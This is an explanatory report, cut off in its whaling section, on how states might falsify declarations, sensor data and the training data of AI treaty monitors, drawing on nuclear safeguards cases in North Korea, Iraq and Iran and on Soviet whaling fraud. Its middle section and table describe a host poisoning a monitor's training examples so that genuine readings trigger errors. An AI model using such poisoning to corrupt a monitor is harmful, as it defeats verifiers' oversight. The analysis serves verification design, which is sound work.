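# Tampering with declarations, sensor feeds and the training data of AI treaty monitors

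## What evidence would an AI treaty monitor use, and who produces it?

Treaties that limit weapons or pollution depend on evidence, and much of it comes from the states being checked. The same would be true of a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments might agree, for example, to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train one AI model, or to report every training run above a certain size. Each government would then have to show the others that it was complying. The inspected state, together with the companies and facilities under its authority, is the *host*. The other state or international body that checks the host's compliance is the *verifier*. The host files a *declaration*, a formal statement of its facilities, materials, chips or activities, and the verifier compares it with whatever other records it can get. Those records could include years of video and meter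 readings, so the verifier would probably give part of the work to an *AI monitor*, a machine-learning system that checks images, records or sensor data for signs of a violation.

A host that wants to cheat could write a false declaration, interfere with the sensors on its territory, or influence the monitor's training data. Its chances of success depend largely on who produces each piece of evidence and who handles it before it reaches the verifier.

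No treaty with verified limits on AI exists yet. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration from a meeting in Paris, listed verification among the matters that urgently need results.

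The detailed work still consists of proposals. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can fail on *correctness*, if something the host declares is false, or on *completeness*, if the host leaves out something it should have declared. If a host declares three data centres with 10,000 chips each, the declaration is incorrect if one of them holds 14,000, and incomplete if the host has an undeclared fourth data centre, even if the figures for the other three are accurate.

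*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates checking declared uses of computing from searching for undeclared ones. It divides undeclared uses into two kinds. A host might hide a whole data centre or a large, scattered stock of chips. It might also declare a data centre but leave out some of the work done there, which an inspector could not detect just by counting the chips.

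It is harder to establish that a declaration is complete, because visits to declared sites cannot rule out an undeclared site elsewhere. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret sites. This is plausible because chip manufacturing is highly concentrated. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, attributes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips to one company, TSMC.

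### Who makes the evidence, and who could change it

Most schemes begin with the host's own declarations. Company staff list the sites and count the chips, then a ministry compiles the figures and sends them on. Anyone involved can change a number before the verifier sees it. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit the sites and recount the chips. The United Nations brief states that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

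Utility records are less independent than they look. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a monitoring network that would draw on power-grid data, chip export data, cloud usage patterns and voluntary *telemetry*, the readings that equipment continuously reports, such as power draw or temperature. Inspectors would follow up anomalies. But an electricity company on the host's territory answers to the host's government, which could have it revise a bill or a load curve. Its records are therefore *host-supplied data*, meaning data that the host made, selected, labelled or had the chance to alter before the verifier received it. Export records are more independent of the host because the seller and the exporting state make them, but they miss smuggled chips and chips that the host makes itself.

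*Independently collected data* comes from instruments that the verifier controls. In a data centre these would mostly be *unattended sensors*, which record while no inspector is present. Scher and Thiergart propose security cameras, chiefly to check that declared chips do not leave the building. Baker and colleagues describe a power meter and a network tap. The meter would record how much electricity the chips draw. This would be an input to compute accounting, which compares what a site could have computed with what it has declared. The tap would intercept the data that chips exchange, so that a verifier could look for discrepancies with the declared work.

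The verifier, or a manufacturer that both sides accept, would build such a device, and its readings would travel over cables and networks on the host's soil. With constant access to the device in its own building, the host could try to open it, alter the readings on their way out or change what the device measures. Seals and digital signatures protect against only some of this tampering. A related proposal is to have the chips themselves log their activity or report their location, which relies even more on hardware in the host's hands. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip would prove its location with a secret cryptographic key, and that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

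Unattended sensors would probably still supply much of the evidence. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. An AI treaty with many members would presumably follow the same pattern.

A government or commercial operator takes satellite images and passes them to the verifier, and the host ordinarily never handles the files. The images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but very little of what happens inside. Baker and colleagues therefore class them as a less robust supplement to their main methods. Harack and colleagues judge that techniques which need no cooperation from the host are of limited use for learning what a state computes.

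A monitor can also use testimony from engineers and technicians, gathered through interviews or a whistleblower programme. The host can coach its staff, threaten them, or decide who is available for interview. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are the readiest option in the RAND paper because they need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are, and how well they lie.

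### Control of the instrument and control of the scene

If a verifier controls an instrument, such as a camera, the host cannot alter the device or its output. But verifiers very rarely control the scene as well, so the host can almost always arrange what the device records.

Accurate measurements can still give a monitor an incomplete picture, as inspections under New START showed. Under this 2010 treaty, which limited deployed US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the inspected side had one hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down the base. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, report that this often gave Russia enough time to move its mobile missile launchers out, and that US inspectors saw it happen. The inspectors' observations and instrument readings of the base were accurate, but the launchers had just left. Similarly, a meter in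 a data centre might measure one supply line accurately while a second line, unknown to the verifier, feeds the same hall.

### Training a monitor and running it

Engineers train an AI monitor on many labelled examples, such as power records marked "training a model" or "answering users' questions". An algorithm adjusts the monitor's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Those numbers normally stay fixed once the verifier starts using the monitor, which then assigns a label or a score to each new record.

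For data centres, the host is a likely source of the monitor's training examples. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise that work. They think it could become feasible if the host granted temporary access to its code, since the verifier would then have correctly labelled examples of the kind of activity it has to judge. This is an advantage, as they say, but it also gives the host influence over which programs run during the access period, and so over what the monitor is trained to treat as normal.

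Corrupted training data can cause wider and longer-lasting errors than a false sensor reading. If the host alters one day's meter reading, the monitor may give a wrong answer about that day, but it works as well as before afterwards, and the verifier might later find a conflicting reading from another instrument. If the host corrupts the training examples, which is called data poisoning, the monitor itself becomes faulty. The error can then recur whenever the relevant pattern appears, at every site where the verifier uses that monitor. The readings that trigger the error can be genuine, in which case checking their authenticity won't reveal the problem.

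### What machine learning already does in nuclear safeguards

The closest working precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections and records, called *safeguards*, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency draws on information from the state, from its own safeguards activities and from any other relevant source, as Parada, Martindale and colleagues explain in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (2024). The last category includes scientific papers, trade databases, news reports and tips from other governments. It matters most for checking whether a state has declared everything, and some of the agency's investigations into undeclared activities began with information from third parties.

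Machine learning helps IAEA staff get through this material. The agency acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023. Analysts compare images of a site from different dates, a technique called change detection, and check any new construction against the state's declarations. The agency has also built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Software also helps review surveillance footage from nuclear facilities, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop. Some ideas from that workshop are still only suggestions, such as using newer models to spot unexpected movements of nuclear material on video.

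The workshop summary also states that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. This leaves the conclusions to people, but it gives less protection against omissions, because an inspector who relies on software to pick out the interesting minutes of video may never watch the rest.

Training data is also a weak point. Parada and colleagues note that images relevant to weapons programmes are scarce because the subject is sensitive and there are few historical cases, and that experts need a lot of time to label them. This scarcity gives each example that an inspected state provides more influence on the trained model.

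### Inspection by satellite

New START expired in February 2026, leaving US and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). In Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026), the nuclear policy expert Pavel Podvig said the treaty's inspections, data exchanges and notifications mattered more than its caps. Three months before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda proposed a way to recover part of that system without sending inspectors, a step Russia opposes. Under their proposal, called *cooperative technical means*, the monitored country actively exposes its weapons to the other side's satellites.

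For missile silos, the verifier would pick a silo and a time window, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. For bombers, radar satellites would image the air bases through cloud and darkness, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the aircraft. When the weather cleared, the system would direct a higher-resolution optical satellite to read a code painted on each bomber, and analysts would compare the codes with the declared locations. Morić and Korda illustrate the counting step with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base.

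In support, they cite a January 2025 assessment in which the US government concluded with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above New START's limits, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. This is fair evidence of what remote monitoring can do, but it is a weak test because it shows confidence that no large violation took place, not the detection of one.

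Under the proposal, the verifier controls the satellites, but the host still controls what they observe. Morić and Korda acknowledge that a host could put inflatables or coverings inside a silo to make it look loaded or empty, and that satellites could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy. They rely on repeated observation because they think small deceptions become costly and risky to sustain. They also rely on each side pledging not to interfere with the other's satellites. CSIS's *A New Era* points out that New START's version of that pledge lapsed with the treaty.

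The scheme would be much less effective for AI. An open silo door can reveal a missile, but a data centre looks much the same from orbit whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. A verifier would need sensors inside the building or records from the host, and either would bring back the problem of who handles the evidence first.

No host has yet had an opportunity to tamper with evidence under an AI treaty, so the entries below are inferences from who would hold each kind of evidence, and when.

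| Point of attack | What the host would falsify | Access it needs | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Lists of sites, chips and computing work | Its own files, and the officials and companies that compile them | Little to write the first version, then upkeep for as long as the agreement lasts, because later declarations must agree with it |
| Sensor streams | Readings from meters, cameras and network taps, or the scene they record | The instrument, its data link or its surroundings, while no inspector is present | As long as the hidden activity continues |
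| Training data | Images, records or labels from which the monitor learns | A role as a supplier of examples, or a way into the verifier's data store | A start before the verifier trains or retrains the monitor, and possibly years of supplying data that looks ordinary |

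## How were false nuclear declarations exposed?

North Korea, Iraq and Iran all gave international inspectors declarations that proved false or that the inspectors could not reconcile with their own measurements. Governments later mistook gaps in Iraq's accounts for proof of hidden weapons.

Inspectors often test a declaration with a *material balance*. They take the state's initial stock of material, add what it produced or imported, and subtract what it used, exported or lost. The result should match the stock they count. Small differences are normal because every measurement has some error, but a larger one means that an entry is wrong or that material has gone somewhere the state did not declare. At least one figure must come from a source other than the state, because a state that supplies every figure can make them balance.

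### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. It filed its initial report on 4 May. The dispute that followed concerned Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of the capital with a small reactor and a building that officials called the Radiochemical Laboratory. A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. Before anyone can use that plutonium in a weapon, a plant must dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. This is called *reprocessing*, and one run of the plant is called a *campaign*.

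According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), North Korean officials said that the laboratory had run one reprocessing campaign, in the spring of 1990, and had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. They said the rods had held about 130 grams, of which the plant recovered about 90 and lost the rest in waste and equipment. Lewis's *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* gives the declared figures as 62 grams recovered from about 90. Any of these amounts would have been far too little for a bomb.

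The inspectors sampled the plutonium, material left in the equipment and several kinds of waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handled the purified plutonium. The operators were willing to provide waste samples but had no equipment for taking them, so they had to improvise a way into the highly radioactive waste. North Korea later said that some of the operators had received excessive doses of radiation.

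North Korea probably did not know how much the wipe samples could reveal. The IAEA had greatly improved its analysis of tiny samples through its work in Iraq. Former agency staff recall in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that North Korea allowed the sampling voluntarily, two years before it became obligatory.

Inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, two months after the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). One was in the mix of plutonium isotopes (plutonium atoms of different masses). The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium is plutonium-240. Chemical separation does not change this mix, so plutonium and waste from the same round of separation should have had matching mixes, but at Yongbyon they did not. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared the plutonium and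 waste to "two gloves" that "don't fit". The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

### How americium dates plutonium

Inspectors could date the campaigns from the glove-box samples. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes americium because it is a different element, so freshly separated plutonium should contain almost none. Americium then builds up again at a rate that nobody can change, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plant separated the plutonium.

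The calculation starts with each isotope's *decay constant*, the rate at which it decays, which is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the half-life. Sturm, Richter and colleagues, in *Feasibility study for the development of plutonium reference materials for age dating*, list half-lives of 14.325 years for plutonium-241 and 432.6 years for americium-241. The decay constants are therefore:

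L1 (plutonium-241) = 0.693 / 14.325 = 0.0484 per year

L2 (americium-241) = 0.693 / 432.6 = 0.0016 per year

Suppose that there are N atoms of plutonium-241 on the day of separation. After t years, N × exp(−L1 × t) of them remain. The others have become americium, and a very small part of that americium has decayed in turn. Dividing the americium by the remaining plutonium-241 makes N cancel out:

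ratio = (L1 / (L1 − L2)) × (exp((L1 − L2) × t) − 1)

The first factor is 1.034, and L1 − L2 is 0.0468. The results below are for a sample that a laboratory measured in 1992.

| Years since separation | exp((L1 − L2) × t) − 1 | Americium-241 / plutonium-241 | Date of campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 1991 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.10 | 1990 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.16 | 1989 |

If North Korea had run only one campaign, in 1990, every glove-box sample should have had a ratio of about 0.10. According to Albright, the IAEA's results instead pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

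The method can be precise with clean material. In *How Old Is It?*, Fitzgerald and Inn recovered the separation date of a 38-year-old laboratory standard to within two weeks. Dust from a working glove box is harder to date. Sturm and colleagues warn that incomplete separation or a mixture of batches can give a false age. Incomplete separation leaves americium in the plutonium, which makes it look too old. A mixture gives an average. Equal parts of one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium have a ratio of about 0.10, so two secret campaigns could pass for the single one that North Korea had declared. Sampling several surfaces makes such a mistake less likely.

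The 1991 date was probably the hardest for North Korea to explain, because leftover americium could make plutonium from 1990 look older, as if it came from 1989, but not newer.

North Korea offered explanations for the other discrepancies. It said waste from a small laboratory experiment in 1975 had become mixed with the newer waste, which would account for the mismatch with the plutonium. It also said the IAEA had overlooked how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box measurements. North Korea provided few operating records to support its case.

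### Grams or kilograms

The measurements suggested that the declaration was false, but they could not show how much plutonium was missing. The number of atoms cancels out of the dating formula, so a speck from a ten-gram batch has the same ratio as a speck from a ten-kilogram batch. The shares of plutonium isotopes do not depend on the size of the batch either.

The inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. Or it might have removed more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out either amount, "grams or kilograms".

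Albright estimated an upper limit from the reactor itself. For a reactor of this type, the kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium produced in a year are roughly:

thermal power in megawatts × share of the year at full power × 365 × 0.0009

At 25 megawatts and 80% of full output, North Korea's reactor would have produced 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year. But the reactor had run poorly at first, and the isotopes in the samples suggested lightly irradiated fuel with a little under 0.3 kilograms of plutonium per tonne. The reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload between half and all of its 50 tonnes of fuel. That fuel would have held between 7 and 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. It was unknown whether North Korea had unloaded it.

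The IAEA wanted to examine two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. Satellite photographs from several years showed that North Korea had covered one with earth and landscaped it. At the other, it had banked soil against a two-storey building and hidden the lower floor. The photographs also showed trenches that had once run from this building towards the reprocessing plant. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen what looked like a one-storey military building. North Korea refused further access, saying that both sites were military and that the agency was using third-party information. In March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, but it later suspended the withdrawal. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance, almost eleven months after the initial report.

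Inspectors had another chance to check North Korea's account when it refuelled the reactor in May 1994. The agency asked for a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, because their irradiation would have shown whether they had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed. North Korea unloaded the fuel quickly and refused to let inspectors choose the rods. It offered samples from the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell where in the core a rod had been. Some of the radioactive isotopes that inspectors needed to reconstruct the rods' history were also decaying, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. North Korea refused to allow instruments on its waste tanks, so the agency could not tell whether anyone was altering the tanks' contents.

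It is still unclear whether North Korea's 1992 declaration was false. The IAEA never verified it, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, and its inspectors left the country in April 2009. Lewis recounts that North Korea later gave the United States thousands of pages of operating records, and that an initial review found no sign of secret plutonium extraction before 1992. Albright, who had set out the case against the declaration in 1994, said the records were consistent with North Korea's account and would have been tremendously difficult to forge. Lewis still lists the agency's measurements, the 1989 shutdown and the camouflaged site as reasons for suspicion, but does not consider them proof that North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb.

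Access to the waste might still settle the matter. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) used simulated measurements to test whether isotopes in a tank of mixed waste could show whether North Korea replaced the reactor's whole core in 1989 or kept the first core until 1994. The analysis favoured the correct history in both cases. When the researchers entered false figures for how heavily North Korea had irradiated the fuel, the results clustered at one end of the permitted range, which showed that the figures were wrong and whether they were too high or too low. The simulation assumed a measurement error of 5%, and real waste could be harder to interpret.

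### Iraq's missing growth medium

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

Iraq's first nuclear declarations, in April 1991, left out its secret uranium enrichment programme. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter, and Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

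Iraq hid its biological programme for much longer. It claimed to have had only a small defensive research project, with ten staff and ten basic research papers. The main evidence against this claim was *growth medium*, a commercial nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM set out the figures in an April 1995 report attached to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

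In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium. Iraq said it was for hospital laboratories, but by Iraq's own figures all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. The shipment would have lasted them almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Hospitals normally buy medium in packages of up to a kilogram because it spoils soon after opening, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It lacked the types that hospitals use most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

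Inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. At the declared rate, hospitals could have used no more than about 1.4 tonnes between 1988 and 1994. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to regional hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed them and the paperwork after the war. By this account, Iraq had sent none to regions without riots and had never replaced the losses, although it still had plenty in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. It also called the whole purchase a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

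UNSCOM concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of its growth medium to make biological weapons. It had already reviewed Iraq's equipment and growth medium in autumn 1994, and the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the 2003 war, quotes UNSCOM's judgement that the biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong". The Iraqi leadership was evidently worried, as Saddam Hussein and his advisers discussed in February 1995 how UNSCOM's chairman might interpret the biological file, according to a catalogue summary of the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995).

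On 1 July 1995, more than three years after its first full biological declaration, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme, but it still denied having put them into weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted the new production figures to account for the missing growth medium. Any material balance has this weakness, because a state that knows which total the inspectors are checking can write a new account to fit it.

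On 7 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew its 4 August declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Hussein Kamel for the concealment. UNSCOM also obtained a large store of documents. The United Nations' October 1995 *Note by the Secretary-General* describes how the admissions also undermined other Iraqi accounts. Iraq had previously declared the same bombs and warheads as chemical weapons, so UNSCOM's accounting of chemical munitions was no longer valid. Iraq had also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it had been making missile engines itself.

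### How a gap in the accounts became a weapon

In 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its weapons without international supervision. This violated the Security Council's terms and made even a true statement about the destruction very difficult to confirm. In a January 1999 report to the United Nations, UNSCOM said that it could not present a biological material balance because it had no firm basis for either side of one.

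Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a successor body, UNMOVIC, now led by Blix. On 27 January 2003 he told the Security Council that Iraq had given little evidence for its claim to have made 8,500 litres of anthrax, and no convincing evidence that it had destroyed them, according to a United Nations summary. He also reported that Iraq had left out of its latest declaration some growth medium that it had declared before. The medium would have been enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*.

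That figure was an estimate of what Iraq could have made, and it held only if the medium had neither spoiled nor gone to other uses. A critique published at the time by MERIP, a Middle East research organisation, argued that the US government was confusing Iraq's possible production before 1991 with its actual production. In February, Blix reported that more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites had turned up only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Many banned items remained unaccounted for, but he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003).

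The US and British governments nevertheless used the gaps in their case for war, and invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) then searched the country and found no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. It found that Iraq had worked on making its own growth medium in the 1990s, but it had no direct evidence that anyone had used this medium to grow anthrax after 1991. It also suspected that Iraq hoped to resume its biological programme one day. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Hussein Kamel had told UN officials in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its biological and chemical weapons.

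The calculation that helped expose a real programme in 1995 supported a false conclusion in 2003. In 1995 UNSCOM could compare the missing medium with other evidence, including unexplained equipment and a supposed animal-feed factory with costly features for handling dangerous microbes. By 2003 inspectors had searched hundreds of sites without finding hidden stocks. This should have made an innocent cause or simple disorganisation a more likely explanation for the gap, although it did not prove that there were no stocks.

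### Iran's uranium particles

The important evidence in Iran was dust. Work with uranium scatters microscopic particles that can stay on floors and walls for years, even after thorough cleaning. Inspectors collect them on cloth wipes, and laboratories can measure the isotopes in a single particle. If the particles turn up where a state has declared no nuclear work, the state has to explain how they got there.

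An early case involved the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said that it had made parts there for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but had not tested them with nuclear material. In 2003 it delayed IAEA sampling and renovated the building in the meantime, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium when they took samples that August. Iran also could not account for 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas from a shipment imported in 1991, and blamed leaking valves for the loss. In October it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop.

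But Iran was largely right about another part of the evidence. It said that the particles of highly enriched uranium had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Pakistan, where the parts originated, later let the IAEA sample similar components. In 2005 the agency concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of these particles.

The later dispute began in 2018, when Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found uranium particles from industrial processing. The agency also asked to visit two other places, near Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for months, saying the requests relied on fabricated intelligence. It gave access in August and September 2020, and inspectors found uranium particles at both sites.

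Iran eventually said that a foreign organisation had once operated a mine at Marivan and could have left the material behind. In 2023 the IAEA accepted this as possible and said that it had no further questions about the particles there at that stage. Iran said that it had found no source for the particles at the other two places and suggested that saboteurs had planted them. The IAEA did not consider these explanations credible.

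In its overall assessment of May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Varamin, Turquzabad and a third site, Lavisan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had then kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018. The agency could not establish where these items were, or whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or still kept it outside safeguards. Iran rejected the report as political and said its security services had found new evidence of sabotage.

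On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable for five months to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Before the attacks, it had estimated that the stock included about 441 kilograms of the most highly enriched material. This new gap in the accounts did not in itself indicate cheating, because it arose from inspectors' lack of access to the stock.

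### Comparing the three cases

| Case | Evidence that contradicted the declaration | Time | Access that inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, plutonium | Isotope ratios in plutonium, waste and glove-box dust | Two months to the first inconsistencies, almost eleven to a finding of non-compliance | Samples from inside a declared plant |
| Iraq, biological weapons | Tonnes of imported growth medium compared with hospital use | More than three years from the first full declaration to the first admission | Import information, hospital figures, stores and factories |
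| Iran, Kalaye workshop | Uranium particles and missing uranium gas | Months | Samples from a workshop that Iran had tried to clean |
| Iran, later sites | Uranium particles | More than six years from the first samples to the 2025 assessment | Samples from undeclared places, after outside information had identified them |

The kind of evidence affected what inspectors could conclude. Isotope ratios in North Korea's samples quickly cast doubt on its claim that it had separated plutonium in only one campaign, but they didn't show how much it had separated. In Iraq, UNSCOM knew how many tonnes of material were missing but not what had happened to them. In Iran, particles showed that uranium had been at a site, but the IAEA needed documents, satellite images and interviews to work out why.

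Access was at least as important as the measurements. North Korea let inspectors into the laboratory before it understood what they could learn there, and kept them out of other sites once it did. A state inspected later will know about americium dating and particle analysis, and is less likely to make the same mistake. The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after a military defeat, so Iraq had much less power to refuse them, but it still kept its biological weapons secret for years. States that join an AI agreement voluntarily would presumably accept weaker inspection powers than those imposed on Iraq.

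In an AI agreement, the closest parallel to Iraq's growth medium would be computer chips, if a verifier tracked them from the factory as Scher and Thiergart propose. As in Iraq, a shortfall in the inspectors' count could mean secret use, but it could also mean resale, breakage or poor bookkeeping. A host that had scrapped old chips without witnesses might not be able to prove its innocence. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring inspectors to record the serial numbers of discarded chips and watch them being destroyed.

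## How were false whaling and ozone reports exposed?

In North Korea in 1992, inspectors could test a declaration with samples from inside the plant. The whaling and ozone treaties have operated without such access. For 24 years the whaling treaty relied on what each country's fleets reported, and false Soviet and Japanese figures went uncorrected for decades. Under the ozone treaty, scientists noticed hidden emissions of a banned gas within about five years, and used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

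### Soviet whaling

Fifteen countries signed the whaling convention in 1946, and it took effect in November 1948. Members used a new body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), to set catch limits, protect the rarest species and fix minimum lengths for others. Each fleet had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales it killed to a statistical bureau. No outside inspectors checked these reports at sea. Soviet whalers worked from factory ships, which processed the whales that smaller catcher boats brought in, and the inspectors on board were Soviet officials. According to Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception*, one fleet commander's own son served as inspector.

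The fleets had strong reasons to break the rules. Soviet planners set production targets with no regard for how many whales were left, and crews that met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. Planners often raised the target after a good year. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham quote a 1966 internal report in which the inspectors of one North Pacific fleet recorded that 4,391 of its 6,006 catches broke the whaling regulations, though the fleet still missed its target.

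Expeditions kept two sets of records, an official log for the IWC and a secret one with the true catch. Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist who joined the factory ship *Sovetskaya Ukraina* in 1964, saw a false entry made for his first whale. A senior colleague logged the animal, a Bryde's whale from the Gulf of Aden, as a sei whale on the orders of the KGB officer on board. Bryde's whales do not live in the Antarctic, the only place where the fleet was supposed to hunt, so a correct entry would have raised suspicion.

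The Soviet Union killed at least 338,336 whales in the Antarctic and reported 185,778, according to *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011). In the North Pacific, it killed at least 190,183 between 1948 and 1979 and reported 169,638, according to *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, by the same researchers. The reported North Pacific total looks fairly accurate, but many of the entries behind it gave the wrong species, sex or length.

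| Species | Antarctic, reported | Antarctic, killed | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 153,686 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |

Soviet fleets reported almost 8,000 more fin whales than they killed in the Antarctic. In the North Pacific, they invented about 1,300 fin whales and more than 3,600 sei whales. Whalers could legally hunt both species, and Ivashchenko and colleagues conclude that some of the false entries stood in for protected whales. The invented whales may also have helped the reported catch match the amount of oil and meat delivered. Another theory is that the Soviet Union inflated its count so that the season would close early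 and rival fleets would go home, but Ivashchenko and Clapham found little support in a quick check of the figures.

Some fleets even falsified their secret reports to their own government. In 1967 the production report of the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet listed 267 humpbacks and no right or gray whales. The scientists and inspectors on the same voyage recorded 36 humpbacks, 132 right whales and 124 gray whales. People who knew the fleets at the time told the researchers to trust the scientists' and inspectors' figures.

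The false reports also misled the IWC into a harmful decision. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. Other members concluded that whalers were taking too many males. The commission therefore cut the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already severely depleted.

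### Why the false figures passed

Other countries had clues that the Soviet whaling data were false. In the early 1960s the IWC asked three scientists to assess the Antarctic stocks. In other countries' data, the whales' average length and the catch for a given amount of effort fell steadily as whales grew scarce. The Soviet data showed no such pattern, so the scientists left out most of the Soviet figures. Sidney Holt, one of the three, told Pacific Standard that it never occurred to them in the 1960s that the Soviet Union was falsifying its statistics (*The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*).

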